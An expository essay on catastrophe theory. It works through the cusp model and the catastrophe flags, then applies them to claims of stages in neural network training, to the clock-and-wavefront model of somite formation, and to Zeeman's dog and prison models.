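# The catastrophe theory controversy and claims of developmental stages in neural network training

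## What catastrophe theory says, and what a claim of stages in training says

Catastrophe theory is a branch of mathematics that deals with systems that change abruptly even though everything acting on them changes smoothly. The French mathematician René Thom developed it in the 1960s and presented it in his 1972 book *Stabilité structurelle et morphogenèse*, which was mainly about the growth of living forms. Christopher Zeeman, a British mathematician, named the theory and applied it to psychology, economics and politics. These applications drew severe criticism before the end of the 1970s.

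Half a century later, researchers use a similar vocabulary for artificial neural networks, the programs behind present-day AI. A network learns through very many small adjustments, yet the curves that track its performance sometimes stay level for a long time and then rise or fall steeply. Some researchers call these episodes phase transitions. Some go further and divide training into developmental stages, meaning periods that differ in kind, not only in degree, from those before and after. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024) cites Thom's book among its reasons for expecting such stages. Whether the subject is an embryo, a child or a network, researchers need a criterion for deciding when a sharp bend in a curve marks a new stage. Thom's mathematics supplies an exact criterion for one class of systems, but whether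 a network in training belongs to that class is a separate question.

### State, potential and control

In *Catastrophe Theory*, Zeeman (1976) describes for general readers a toy that shows all the parts of the theory. A cardboard disk turns on a pivot at its centre. Two rubber bands pull on one point near the rim. The far end of one band is pinned to the board, and the experimenter moves the far end of the other by hand. The angle of the disk is the *state*. For a given position of the hand, the energy stored in the bands as a function of the disk's angle is the *potential*. Friction brings the disk to rest at a local minimum of the potential. The two coordinates of the hand are the *control variables*, which are set from outside and change the shape of the potential.

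Over most of the board, the disk follows the hand smoothly. At certain positions, though, the minimum where the disk rests merges with a neighbouring maximum and vanishes, and the disk swings to another minimum. A *bifurcation* is a change like this in the number or stability of the resting states as a control moves.

Catastrophe theory relies on the state settling quickly while the controls change so slowly that the state is nearly always at rest. *Resilience, Tipping Points, and Hysteresis* (Grindrod, 2026) uses this separation into fast and slow variables to approach tipping points, and from there reaches catastrophe theory. The separation is also where neural networks fit the theory worst.

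### Thom's theorem and its conditions

Thom's theorem classifies what can happen where a resting state appears or vanishes. It applies to generic families of smooth potentials (those with derivatives of every order) that depend on at most four control variables. Near any point where the slope is zero, such a family behaves, after a smooth change of coordinates, either like an ordinary quadratic minimum, maximum or saddle, or like one of seven standard forms. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Thom catastrophes* lists the fold, which needs one control variable; the cusp, which needs two; the swallowtail and two "umbilics", which need three; and the butterfly and a third umbilic, which need four. Of the seven, only the fold and the cusp can occur with two control variables, as Robbin (2013) sets out in *Thom's Catastrophe Theory and Zeeman's model of the Stock Market*.

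The theorem applies only to generic potentials, which in the case of two controls are those that meet a requirement on their first three derivatives. Generic potentials are typical in the sense that a small disturbance leaves a generic potential generic, and every potential has generic ones arbitrarily close to it. A potential with a special symmetry may well fail the requirement. The theorem is also local and describes only the neighbourhood of one equilibrium, not how the neighbourhoods fit together. Because the change of coordinates may stretch and bend every axis, the theorem determines only a shape, and nobody can deduce from it the temperature or dose at which a jump will occur.

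The theorem allows any number of state variables. In Robbin's statement of the fold and the cusp, all but one of them appear only as squares, so a system with millions of variables can still have a cusp in which only one direction matters.

Zeeman's popular account states the condition that the process must minimise or maximise some function. A few lines later, Zeeman omits this condition and writes that wherever a continuously changing force has an abrupt effect, "the process must be described by a catastrophe." That does not follow, because the theorem does not show that a given system has such a function, called a potential, or which measurable quantities control the system. Researchers have to establish both for each case.

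### The cusp, worked through

The cusp is the simplest catastrophe in which a smooth response in one region becomes a jump between two stable states in another. Its potential is

V = x⁴/4 − a x²/2 − b x,

where x is the state and a and b are the controls. Van der Maas and Molenaar (1995), in *Catastrophe analysis of discontinuous development*, use this form in their work on children's reasoning; other authors exchange the letters or reverse the signs. The resting states lie where the slope of V is zero:

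x³ − a x − b = 0.

A solution is a minimum, and so stable, when the second derivative 3x² − a is positive.

When a is fixed at 3 and b is well below −2, the equation has one solution, far to the left. As b rises, the state gradually moves right, from −2 at b = −2, through about −1.73 at b = 0, to −1 at b = 2. There the equation factorises as (x + 1)²(x − 2) = 0, and the double root at −1 is where the minimum meets the neighbouring maximum. Once b exceeds 2, the only remaining resting state is the one on the right, so the state jumps from −1 to 2.

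If we now lower b again, the state stays in the right-hand minimum instead of jumping back at b = 2, because that minimum still exists. The state slides from 2 to about 1.73 at b = 0 and to 1 at b = −2. There the equation becomes (x − 1)²(x + 2) = 0, and the state jumps from 1 to −2.

With a = −3 the second derivative is 3x² + 3, which is always at least 3, so there is one minimum for every b. The same sweep of b from −2 to 2 moves the state continuously from about −0.6 to 0.6.

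The boundary between the two kinds of behaviour is the curve 27b² = 4a³, which gives b = ±2 for a = 3. Its two branches get closer as a falls and meet in a point at a = 0. The cusp is named after this pointed shape. In the literature, a is called the *splitting* variable, because raising it splits one resting state into two, and b is called the *normal* variable.

### Eight flags

Experimenters seldom know a real system's potential, so in a 1981 textbook Robert Gilmore listed eight *catastrophe flags*, observable signs that a system is near a bifurcation. The worked example shows all eight.

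A *sudden jump* occurs at a = 3, where raising b from 1.99 to 2.01 moves the state by about 3 units. At a = −3, the same step moves it by 0.005. *Bimodality* appears when one observes many copies of the system at once. If a is 3 for all of them and b varies between −2 and 2, their states lie between −2 and −1 or between 1 and 2. *Inaccessibility* means that the system cannot rest in some states, whatever the value of b. When a is 3, these are the states between −1 and 1, where the second derivative 3x² − 3 is negative.

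*Hysteresis* is the difference between the upward jump at b = 2 and the downward jump at b = −2. *Divergence* appears when a changes while b stays fixed. If two systems start at a = −3, one with b = 0.01 and one with b = −0.01, both rest almost at zero. When a rises to 3, the first ends near 1.73 and the second near −1.73.

The last three flags arise because the minimum flattens before it disappears. On the left-hand branch at a = 3, the second derivative is 6 when b = 0, about 1.2 when b = 1.9, and zero at b = 2. A state displaced slightly from rest returns at a rate proportional to this number, so recovery takes five times as long at b = 1.9 as at b = 0, which is *critical slowing down*. Under weak random noise, the variance of the state grows in the same proportion, which is *anomalous variance*. A small steady push shifts the resting state by an amount inversely proportional to the second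 derivative, so the shift grows without limit as b approaches 2, which is *divergence of linear response*.

A fast but continuous change can look like a real discontinuity. When a = −0.1, there is only one resting state for each value of b, so no bifurcation occurs. But near b = 0 the state moves ten units for every unit of b, and on a coarse plot it would seem to jump. *Complex systems research in Psychology*, a textbook by van der Maas, proposes distinguishing the two cases by freezing the control in mid-change. If the change is smooth, the state stops where it is, since every intermediate value is a resting state, whereas in a discontinuous change it carries on to the far side. Without this intervention, a record of the state over time may look the same in both cases.

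The same example shows which flags are weak. If b varies evenly between −1 and 1 across many copies of this smooth system, states near zero are about thirty times rarer than states near the ends, so the distribution has two humps. Van der Maas and Molenaar treat the jump and bimodality as necessary but not sufficient signs of a catastrophe. They count anomalous variance as unique to catastrophe models and think critical slowing down probably is too, but at a = −0.1 both variance and recovery time peak at x = 0, where the second derivative dips to 0.1, although nothing bifurcates. Petraitis and Dudgeon (2015) also note in *Cusps and butterflies*, a review of marine ecosystems, that slowing down occurs in smooth, threshold-like shifts. The flags that discriminate well are therefore inaccessibility, hysteresis and divergence, and testing for the last two requires an experimenter who can move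 the controls.

Noise weakens even these signs. At a = 3 and b = 0 the two minima are equally deep, and enough noise will move the system into the deeper one soon after b passes zero in either direction. Zeeman notes that water ordinarily boils and condenses at the same temperature and pressure, a jump without hysteresis, although careful heating can take the liquid well past its boiling point. Petraitis and Dudgeon warn that noisy systems may not show divergence either. Hysteresis is therefore good evidence for a bifurcation, but failing to find it is only weak evidence against one.

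### What happens in training

A neural network computes an output from an input using a large set of adjustable numbers, its *weights*. The small language model that Hoogland and colleagues train has about 3 million weights. Its input is text split into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and its output is a probability for each possible next token. The *loss* measures how wrong the outputs are. For a language model, it is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model assigned to the actual next token. A model that always assigned that token a probability of 1/4 would have a loss of about 1.39.

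Training reduces the loss by *gradient descent*. The computer works out in which direction in the space of weights the loss falls fastest, moves the weights a short way in that direction, and repeats this many thousands of times:

new weights = old weights − (step size) × (gradient of the loss).

In practice each step uses a small random batch of the data, so the path is noisy. Researchers save copies of the weights, called *checkpoints*, during training and can measure any property of them later. A single number, the *seed*, determines the random starting weights and batch order. Runs with different seeds are independent repeats of the same experiment.

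Someone who claims that training has stages plots a quantity against training time for such a series of checkpoints, marks boundaries on the curve, and asserts that the network is doing or building something different on either side of each boundary. The quantity may be the loss, a test score, or something computed from the weights, such as the local learning coefficient, which Hoogland and colleagues use to measure how flat the loss is around a checkpoint.

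Neural network training maps easily onto Thom's theory. The loss corresponds to the potential, and the weights correspond to the state. The controls are the data and any training settings that change the loss itself. The step size is not a control in this sense, because it changes only how the weights move across the loss. Hoogland and colleagues give much the same account, treating the loss as a governing potential that encodes the data distribution.

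Thom's theory describes a state that sits at a minimum while the landscape slowly changes under it. In ordinary training, however, the controls, which are the data distribution and the settings, stay fixed. The loss therefore remains one fixed function, and the weights move across it from a random start towards some low region. Freezing the controls halfway through a steep drop in the loss would reveal nothing, because they were already fixed and the weights would keep moving. Hysteresis also has no meaning until somebody varies the data or a setting in both directions.

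A second mismatch appears even in a network with two weights. Suppose the network multiplies its input by u and then by v, and its task is to return the input unchanged. Up to scale, the loss is ½(1 − uv)², which is zero everywhere on the curve uv = 1, so the weights can move along that curve without changing the loss. Thom's list covers only minima of finite *codimension*, a measure of how complicated a critical point is, and a point on a curve of minima has infinite codimension. Large networks have many directions in which the weights can move without changing the loss, a property known as *degeneracy*. In bifurcation theory, degeneracy matters mainly at the boundary between stages, where a minimum flattens and vanishes, but Hoogland and colleagues track how it changes during a stage. They present the link to Thom as motivation for their hypothesis and do not apply his theorem.

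### Five meanings of "phase transition"

The phrase "phase transition" has at least five meanings in work on neural networks, and evidence that supports a claim in one sense may be irrelevant to a claim in another.

*A bifurcation under a moving control.* This is the meaning closest to Thom. Give the two-weight network a penalty on large weights, γ(u² + v²)/2, a common training setting called weight decay. Along the line u = v = x, where its minima lie, the loss becomes

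½ + 2[x⁴/4 − (1 − γ)x²/2],

which apart from constants is the cusp potential with a = 1 − γ and b = 0. With γ above 1 the best the network can do is to set both weights to zero and learn nothing. As γ falls through 1 that resting state splits into two, and the network begins to fit its data. *Exact Phase Transitions in Deep Learning* (2022) analyses transitions of this kind and proves that in a network of finite depth the lowest achievable training loss never jumps as a setting varies, even at a transition. Observing one means training many networks, each at its own setting, and comparing where they end up.

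*A Model Zoo on Phase Transitions in Neural Networks* (2025) similarly divides the space of settings into five phases, according to the training loss and the shape of the loss around the trained network. It treats the number of training iterations as a control parameter, along with noise in the data. By the definitions above, however, the number of iterations is not a control parameter, because training for longer changes the network's state but not the loss function.

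In statistical physics, a transition is an abrupt change in the collective behaviour of very many parts, and it is perfectly abrupt only in the limit of infinite size. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) dates the serious use of the idea for neural networks to the 1990s. Its example is the perceptron, a minimal network that sorts inputs into two classes by the sign of one weighted sum. The perceptron's ability to learn changes sharply when the ratio of examples to weights crosses a critical value. A counting formula that Thomas Cover published in 1965 shows how size affects this change when the examples have random labels. A perceptron with 10 weights can fit 91 percent of all labellings of 15 examples and 15 percent of all labellings of 25. With 100 weights and the same ratios, 150 and 250 examples, the shares are above 99.9 percent and below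 0.1 percent. Because the change sharpens as the network grows, testing for a transition in this sense means repeating the measurement at several sizes.

*A shift of a Bayesian posterior as data grow.* Bayesian inference assigns probabilities across all possible weights and updates this distribution, the posterior, using the data. Which region of weights has the most probability depends on its misfit, which counts in proportion to the number of examples n, and on a penalty for complexity, which grows only with the logarithm of n. Suppose a simple region's loss is 0.01 higher per example than a complex region's, and its penalty is 5 log n smaller. Ignoring smaller terms, the odds favour the simple region by about 4 to 1 at 4,000 examples, and the complex region by more than 1,600 to 1 at 5,000. This shift comes from changing the amount of data and completing the inference each time. Gradient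 descent on a fixed loss is a different procedure, and Hoogland and colleagues, who base their method of dividing training on this theory, call the connection an analogy.

A loss curve can show a plateau followed by a sharp drop when training escapes a saddle on a fixed loss. A saddle is a point where the loss is level to first order but still falls in some direction. The two-weight network without weight decay has one at u = v = 0, where the loss is ½. From there, the loss falls if both weights grow with the same sign and rises if they grow with opposite signs. Training that starts close to this point moves slowly at first because the gradient is tiny, and then the loss drops quickly. No control has changed, and no resting state has appeared or vanished. In *Phase transitions reveal hierarchical structure in deep neural networks*, Ersoy, Cardozo Licha and Wiesner (2025) argue that saddles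 govern phase transitions in deep networks generally. They report that in networks for recognising handwritten digits, saddles induce transitions between models that encode different classes of digit.

*A fast change in some score.* Often the phrase means only that a measured quantity changed its behaviour during training. *New Evidence of the Two-Phase Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks* (2025) collects examples. In one, the sharpness of the loss, its curvature in the steepest direction, grows steadily while the loss declines smoothly, and then hovers around a threshold. In another, the experimenters trained two copies of a partly trained network on different random batches. Copies made early in training ended in separate basins of the loss, while copies made late stayed in the same one. This experiment resembles a test for divergence and shows that the timing affects where the network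 ends up. The sharpness curve alone involves no such intervention. A steep rise or sudden levelling in a measure like sharpness may come from any of the four processes above, or from steady learning that the measure registers unevenly.

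## Models of the growing embryo: Thom's forms and the segment clock

Thom's account of the embryo builds on a picture by the British embryologist Conrad Waddington, who compared a developing cell to a ball rolling down a hillside. Near the top, the hillside has a single valley, which forks lower down, and each branch forks again. The branch where the ball ends up represents the type of tissue the cell becomes. If something nudges the ball, the valley walls steer it back to the floor, much as embryos recover from small disturbances.

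In "Topological Models in Biology" (1969), and at greater length in his 1972 book, Thom expressed this picture mathematically. In his model, a cell's state is the set of concentrations of its chemicals, and each type of tissue corresponds to a stable state, in the simplest case a minimum of a potential. The four controls are the cell's three spatial coordinates in the embryo and time, which is why a theorem limited to four controls interested Thom. If the proposal is right, wherever a boundary between tissues appears, ends or splits, its form should locally match one of the seven catastrophes.

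The theorem also corrects Waddington's drawing. In the cusp potential, a valley forks into two equal branches only if b is exactly zero as a rises through zero, and any other value of b breaks the symmetry. With b = 0.01, the old valley bends to one side, and a second valley forms across a ridge from it once a passes about 0.09. A ball on the floor of the old valley enters the new one only if something pushes it over the ridge or the old valley disappears.

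### A catastrophe for spikes and hairs

Thom associated the elliptic umbilic, a catastrophe with three controls, with needles, spikes and hairs. Its potential has two state variables, x and y:

V = x³/3 − xy² + w(x² + y²) − ux − vy.

Let u, v and w be the coordinates of a point in the embryo, with w measured along the axis of the future spike. For positive w, the potential has a minimum only if the point (u, v) lies inside a triangle with inward-curving sides, whose corners are 3w² from its centre. As w falls to zero, the triangle shrinks to a point. The cells that can rest at this minimum therefore fill a region that is triangular in cross-section and tapers to a sharp tip.

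A smooth change of coordinates can bend and stretch this three-cornered region, but it cannot remove a corner or add a fourth. Taken literally, the model is wrong about any spike with a round cross-section near its tip, as many hairs have. A defender could answer that the form describes the chemical field that starts the organ, and that later growth rounds the organ off. Nobody could check this without knowing which chemicals x and y stand for, and the model does not identify them.

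The theorem determines only shapes, so the model does not predict how long a spike will be or when it will appear. Thom did not regard this as a defect, because he wanted a theory of form that did not depend on the material in which the form occurs. He held that explanation is valuable even without calculation, and he repeated an old contrast between Descartes, who explained everything and calculated nothing, and Newton, who did the reverse.

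### A fixed number of segments

Zeeman and the embryologist Jonathan Cooke took up a narrower problem, the formation of *somites*. These are blocks of tissue that form in pairs beside the future spinal cord, one pair after another from head to tail, and later give rise to the vertebrae and trunk muscles. A chick embryo forms a pair about every 90 minutes and about 50 pairs in all.

The number of somites hardly varies within a species. Baker, Schnell and Maini put the variation below 5 percent in *Formation of Vertebral Precursors*, although embryos differ widely in their amount of tissue. Waddington and Elizabeth Deuchar, and later Cooke, increased this difference by adding tissue to early amphibian embryos or removing it. According to François and Mochulska's *Waves, patterns and bifurcations* (2024), the larger embryos made larger somites.

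Two theories of pattern formation do not easily explain this result. In Alan Turing's theory, chemicals react and diffuse until they settle into stripes. The reaction and diffusion rates determine the spacing of the stripes, so a small embryo should have fewer. The stripes should also appear at roughly the same time, not one by one. In Lewis Wolpert's theory, a chemical gradient runs along the body and each boundary forms at its own threshold concentration. A snake with more than 200 vertebrae would need implausibly many thresholds.

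### How the clock and the front set the number

Cooke and Zeeman (1976) describe the model they propose in *A clock and wavefront model* as qualitative, and it contains no equations. In the model, a gradient laid down early along the body sets how fast each cell develops internally. Cells near the head develop faster than cells near the tail, so cells reach the same point in their development in order from head to tail.

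At that point each cell changes abruptly. This is the model's "catastrophe", and Baker and colleagues suggest that it could be the sudden change in movement and stickiness that cells show when they form a somite. The changes spread from head to tail as a wave, but no cell triggers its neighbour, just as a row of alarm clocks set a minute apart would ring in sequence without affecting one another. Cooke and Zeeman called such a wave *kinematic*.

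A front like this would convert the tissue smoothly and leave no blocks, so the model adds an oscillator that runs in step in all the cells. As *Mechanisms of vertebrate segmentation* (Keynes and Stern, 1988) describes it, cells can segment only during one part of the cycle. Cells that the front reaches during the other part accumulate, then segment as a group when the permissive part returns.

The length of a somite is then the front's speed multiplied by the clock's period, and the number of somites is the front's total travel time divided by that period. If the front takes 75 hours to pass along the body and the clock's period is 1.5 hours, the embryo makes 50 somites. If the body is 10 millimetres long, each somite measures 0.2 millimetres. In an embryo half as long, the gradient spans the same range of times over half the distance, so the front moves at half the speed and the embryo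 makes 50 somites of 0.1 millimetres.

François and Mochulska supply the missing equations. Their potential for a cell is

F = z⁴/4 − pz²/2 + μtz,

where z is the cell's state, p its position (larger towards the tail), t the time and μ a constant. This is the cusp potential with a = p and b = −μt. Cells start in the upper minimum, which represents unsegmented tissue, and the lower minimum represents somite. The upper minimum disappears when 27(μt)² = 4p³, which for a cell at p = 3 is at μt = 2 and for a cell at p = 12 is at μt = 16. The front is the set of cells that are just losing their upper minimum.

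In this version the clock periodically pushes z downwards in every cell. Suppose a push lowers z by 1 at μt = 2. For cells between p = 3 and about p = 3.8, the upper minimum still exists, but the ridge beside it is less than 1 away, so these cells all cross together and form a block. Cells further back return to where they were. The second minimum makes the effect of a short push permanent.

Other features of the reconstruction depend on arbitrary choices. As written, the front's speed falls as t^(−1/3), so somites shrink towards the tail. François and Mochulska note that this could explain why real somites get smaller, but that it results from putting position and time in separate terms of the potential. With a weak or slow clock, some cells lose their upper minimum between pushes, and the front advances partly in blocks and partly smoothly.

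### Heat shock

The model implies that cells commit to segmenting before any boundary is visible. In 1976 Tom Elsdale, Pearson and Whitehead reported experiments in which they briefly warmed embryos of the frog *Xenopus* to about 37 °C and looked for disturbed somites. According to Keynes and Stern's summary of this work, one shock produced one localised group of abnormal somites, which appeared only after a delay. The experimenters inferred that the shock had disturbed the front at one point in its passage, and that the delay was the time between a cell's commitment and its visible change.

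It is doubtful whether this result counts as a successful prediction. Baker and colleagues write that Cooke and Zeeman arrived at their model from heat-shock observations, whereas the Node's *First issues* (2025), a profile of Elsdale, dates his first paper on somites to after the model. The result also concerns the front and does not reveal a clock, since a travelling front with no oscillator could produce a single damaged patch after a delay.

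In 1988 Keynes and Stern observed that all the evidence offered for the model came from heat shock, and that chick embryos reacted differently. One shock produced up to four abnormal patches in chicks, separated by six or seven normal somites. A single shock should not repeatedly damage a front that passes each place once. Forming six or seven somites takes about as long as one cell division cycle in this tissue, so Stern and colleagues proposed that the division cycle groups the cells. Roy, Prince and Ho also found repeated defects in zebrafish (*Heat shock produces periodic somitic disturbances in the zebrafish embryo*, 1999), with the first defect usually five somites behind the one that was forming at the time of the shock.

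Even the constancy of somite number had exceptions. Keynes and Stern cite mouse embryos in which a drug killed up to 80 percent of the cells and greatly changed the number of somites. They also cite species from fish to mammals in which abnormal temperatures changed the number. The temperature results can still fit a model with a clock and a front, because the number changes whenever warming speeds up one more than the other.

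### An oscillating gene in the chick

Direct evidence for an oscillator came 21 years after the model. Palmeirim, Henrique and colleagues (1997), in *Avian hairy Gene Expression Identifies a Molecular Clock Linked to Vertebrate Segmentation*, studied a chick gene they named *c-hairy1*, a relative of a gene that helps lay out the segments of fruit flies. They stained embryos for the gene's messenger RNA, the working copy a cell makes when the gene is active. Embryos with the same number of somites had very different patterns in the unsegmented tissue. Some had a broad zone of activity near the tail, some a narrower band further forward, and some a thin stripe near the next somite.

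Staining kills the tissue, so nobody could watch one embryo go through these patterns. Palmeirim and colleagues instead cut the rear part of each embryo along the midline, fixed one half immediately, and kept the other alive in culture before fixing it. After 30 to 60 minutes, the two halves always differed (18 embryos). After 90 minutes, the time a chick embryo takes to form one somite, they matched (25 embryos), and they matched again after 270 minutes (3 embryos).

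The shorter cultures count against a period of 45 minutes, which would also produce a match at 90 minutes. In the examples shown, the pattern advanced by one of its three stages in 30 minutes, as a 90-minute cycle requires, whereas a 45-minute cycle would have advanced it by two. A survey of 71 embryos found 24, 22 and 25 in the three stages, which suggests that each lasts about half an hour.

The experimenters then tested whether the band moved because active cells were migrating forwards. Dye-marked cells stayed level in the two halves while the band moved past them (8 embryos). They also tested whether a signal was spreading from the tail. The pattern continued on schedule after they cut the tail end off (8 embryos), and it also continued in tissue isolated from its surroundings (31 embryos). The wave is therefore kinematic. Pascoal and Palmeirim explain in *Portuguese contributions to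 the discovery and characterization of the embryonic molecular clock* that each cell oscillates by itself, slightly out of step with its neighbours, which makes the band appear to move.

The division cycle became a much less likely timekeeper because it takes about nine hours in this tissue, six times the measured period. *c-hairy1* did not seem to drive the clock either. The oscillation continued for the first hour after treatment with a drug that blocked most protein production, which should have stopped the gene from acting through its protein. Palmeirim and colleagues concluded that the gene was probably an output of the clock.

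The real oscillator differs from the pacemaker Cooke and Zeeman assumed, which keeps all cells in step and runs independently of the change at the front. In embryos, the waves sweep from tail to head, and each cell's cycle slows as the cell nears the point of segmentation. A computer simulation accompanying the 1997 paper reproduced the pattern with a front that smoothly slowed the clock and finally stopped it, without a sudden jump between two stable states.

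Comparisons between species support the counting rule. François and Mochulska give 315 segments for a snake and 65 for a mouse. A snake's somites are also about five times shorter than a mouse's, relative to the length of the unsegmented tissue. Both differences fit a clock that runs about five times faster in the snake, relative to body growth.

### The front and its rivals

In 2001, the signalling protein FGF8 became a candidate for the molecule that controls the front. It is abundant at the tail and scarcer towards the head, and cells seem to become committed where its signal falls low enough. When experimenters placed an FGF8-soaked bead in chick embryo tissue, several small somites formed ahead of the bead and a large one behind it. Baker and colleagues reviewed these results in 2003 alongside the clock and wavefront model, the cell-division model and a third model by the German theorist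 Hans Meinhardt. They judged it premature to favour any of the three.

Meinhardt had also predicted an oscillator before anyone found one. In his 1982 model, cells alternate between front-half and back-half somite identity, and diffusing substances fix this alternation into stripes. His oscillator produces the two halves of each somite, whereas Cooke and Zeeman's marks off whole somites. According to the Max Planck Institute for Biology's *Somite formation*, the model also predicted that the same cycle switches on the HOX genes, which give segments their regional identity. The clock does control these genes, but the original scheme of one gene for each pair of half-somites proved wrong.

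An experiment with Noggin, a protein that blocks another signalling pathway, favours Meinhardt's view of the clock's role. Tissue treated with Noggin formed somite-like balls of normal size almost simultaneously, without a clock. The balls were clustered like a bunch of grapes, and cells of front and back character were mixed up inside them. This suggests that cells can gather into blocks mechanically, while the clock supplies the order within and between the blocks. But Meinhardt's model also has a difficulty. If front and back halves simply alternate, the boundary inside a somite looks the same as the boundary between two somites. Meinhardt suggested that a third cell state marks the outer boundary, but some zebrafish mutants form well-defined somites only two cells long, which leaves no cell for the third state.

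François and Mochulska report that, in observations of single zebrafish cells, the cells nearest the head in each future somite stop oscillating last. This complicates the idea of one smooth front, because if a front moved steadily from head to tail, those cells would stop first.

Recent work on Erk, an enzyme that FGF signalling activates inside cells, has changed how the model relates the clock to the front. In the textbook version, the two acted independently, and a boundary formed where a steadily retreating gradient fell to a fixed threshold. Ozbudak (2023), in *Periodic inhibition of Erk activity drives sequential somite segmentation*, an interview about a paper in *Nature*, explains why this version fails. In zebrafish, the clock periodically represses Erk activity, which therefore rises and falls with the clock, as earlier work had indicated for mice. Ozbudak's group had also found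 in 2018 that a boundary forms where Erk activity differs between neighbouring cells by a critical ratio, not where it reaches a fixed level. Cooke and Zeeman had assumed that cells at the front did not need to keep interacting with one another.

The group then tested the causal claim in zebrafish that lack the clock genes, which form no proper somite boundaries. When they gave these fish pulses of a drug that lowers Erk activity, boundaries appeared. Periodic repression of Erk is therefore enough to produce boundaries without the clock's travelling waves. The experiment strongly supports a periodic signal acting on a gradient, but it contradicts the idea that the two are independent. Researchers are still revising the model, and the Node lists a self-organising version from 2024.

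None of this work establishes that cells at the front undergo a catastrophe in Thom's sense. That would require evidence that the cells have two stable states at the same signal level, and the most direct evidence would be hysteresis. To test for it, an experimenter would lower the FGF signal until cells commit, raise it again, and record whether they revert and at what level. The bead experiments come close to the second step, raising the signal again. Beads placed in tissue nearer the head than a line about four somites behind the newest boundary had no effect, so extra FGF8 does not make those cells revert. A switch with two stable states would explain this, but so would a loss of sensitivity to FGF8 as cells mature.

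### What the theorem contributed

François and Mochulska point out that the rule that somite length equals front speed times clock period follows from the units alone, since a speed and a period can be combined into a length in only one way. The rule therefore needs no theorem, and it would also hold if cells changed gradually at the front. Meinhardt arrived at an oscillator through reaction-diffusion chemistry, without catastrophe theory.

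Catastrophe theory gave Zeeman a reason to expect a sharp, moving frontier in tissue where every chemical gradient is smooth. It also led him to distinguish a hidden *primary wave*, in which cells lose one of their stable states, from a *secondary wave* of visible change that follows after a delay. That distinction fits the heat-shock results and remains useful to biologists. But a switch with two stable states is what makes a brief tick of the clock permanent, and the biophysicist Max Delbrück had proposed in 1949 that such switches could explain lasting differences between cells. Thom and Waddington discussed his paper in letters in 1967. The 1997 experiments confirmed an oscillator, but their results would have been the same if the change at the front were gradual.

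## Zeeman's models of dogs, prisons and wars, and the attack on them

Biologists could test the clock and wavefront model on living embryos, but Zeeman did most of his modelling in the human sciences, where such experiments are rare and people disagree even about what the axes of a graph should measure. His models of an angry dog, a troubled prison and a nation near war all use the cusp, but some add much more than others to the facts they were built from.

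### Attack or flight

Konrad Lorenz, a founder of the study of animal behaviour, held that two conflicting drives, rage and fear, govern aggression, and that an observer can gauge both from a dog's face. An open mouth or bared teeth indicate rage, and flattened ears indicate fear. Zeeman used rage and fear as the controls of a cusp and the dog's behaviour as its state, on a scale from retreat through cowering, avoidance, neutrality, growling and snarling to attack. In the notation of the earlier example, b is roughly rage minus fear, and a grows with both.

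Zeeman's model of the dog starts from four familiar observations. An angry dog attacks, a frightened dog flees, a dog that is neither does something neutral, and a dog that is both will attack or flee but is unlikely to stay indifferent. Zeeman deduces the whole folded surface from the last of these. Saunders (1980), in *An Introduction to Catastrophe Theory*, notes that the surface reproduces the known behaviour and also implies sudden jumps and hysteresis. If an attacking dog becomes steadily more afraid, it should keep attacking for a while after fear has overtaken rage, and then abruptly run. A cowering dog that becomes angrier should attack only some time after rage has overtaken fear. Predicting the dog's behaviour therefore requires knowing its recent history as well as its present mood. The surface also implies divergence. If rage and fear rise together in two neutral dogs, a slight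 difference between them at the start may lead one to attack and the other to flee.

However, two kinds of behaviour do not by themselves imply hysteresis. Imagine a dog that chooses afresh in each encounter and attacks with a probability that rises smoothly with rage minus fear. When rage and fear are equal, it attacks half the time, flees half the time and is never neutral. But its odds of attacking in a given mood are the same whether it was angrier or more afraid a minute earlier. Hysteresis is therefore the prediction that goes beyond the starting facts. The cusp model also predicts that the gap between the two switching points widens as both emotions become more intense.

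Lorenz's indicators would make this hard to test. Bared teeth are used to measure rage, which is a control variable, but they are also part of snarling, which is a point on the behaviour scale. Measured rage and measured behaviour will therefore agree to some extent whatever shape the surface has. An experimenter would have to raise and lower the provocation directly and record the levels at which the dog's behaviour switches.

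Some critics thought aggression too complex to measure on a single axis. The mathematician Ian Stewart, one of the theory's most active defenders, answers them in *Catastrophe Theory: State of the Art and Potential Applications* (1983), a report for the US Office of Naval Research. He explains that Thom's theorem allows for a thousand measurements of aggressive behaviour, provided that only two controls are operating. The theorem also requires a potential, and Stewart admits that limiting the controls is difficult in practice. A physicist measuring electrical resistance can purify copper and hold its temperature constant, but researchers have not yet found an equivalent way to limit the controls on a dog's behaviour.

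Zeeman called the model "phenomenological", meaning that it describes the behaviour without explaining it. He had also applied the same surface to fish that guard a nest, with the intruder's size and the distance from the nest as controls. The fish should begin to defend the nest at one distance and give up the chase only at a larger one. Colgan, Nowell and Stokes tested this in Lake Opinicon, Ontario, by moving a wooden dummy towards and away from the nests of pumpkinseed sunfish. Stewart reports that the fish attacked when the dummy came within about 13 centimetres and stopped when it had withdrawn to about 18.

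The difference between the two distances suggested that there could be a neutral zone between neighbouring nests. If the outer circle of one nest touches the inner circle of the next, the nests lie 31 centimetres apart, and another fish can swim along the 5-centimetre strip between the inner circles without provoking either owner. According to Stewart, nobody had thought of such a zone before the experiment. The result is good evidence for hysteresis but weaker evidence for a cusp, because a fish that takes time to calm down would also pursue an intruder beyond the distance at which it first reacted. To tell a cusp from slow calming, an experimenter would have to move the dummy very slowly, and then vary its size to see whether the difference between the two distances shrinks and finally disappears.

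### Gartree prison, 1972

Zeeman and four co-authors also modelled the 1972 disturbances at Gartree, an English high-security prison. The model's state is the level of disorder, and its controls are tension and alienation. Disorder should rise and fall with tension when alienation is low, but when alienation is high, it should stay low as tension mounts and then jump.

*The Rise and Fall of Catastrophe Theory Applications in Economics* (Rosser, 2003) describes how the team turned these ideas into numbers. They measured alienation as "punishment plus segregation" and tension as the sum of sickness, applications to the governor and welfare visits. They plotted the prison's record against these two quantities and read two cusps into the scatter of points. Critics called the variables arbitrary and the statistical method improper. Rosser wants to rehabilitate the theory but finds most of this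 criticism valid.

The choice of variables is itself a problem. Adding sickness to welfare visits assumes that one case of either indicates the same amount of tension. If sickness counts double, every point on the plot moves, and a curve that separated quiet from disorder may no longer do so. The measure of alienation has a more serious fault, because staff punish and segregate prisoners after trouble as well as before it. A rise in measured alienation may therefore be partly an effect of the disorder it is supposed to explain.

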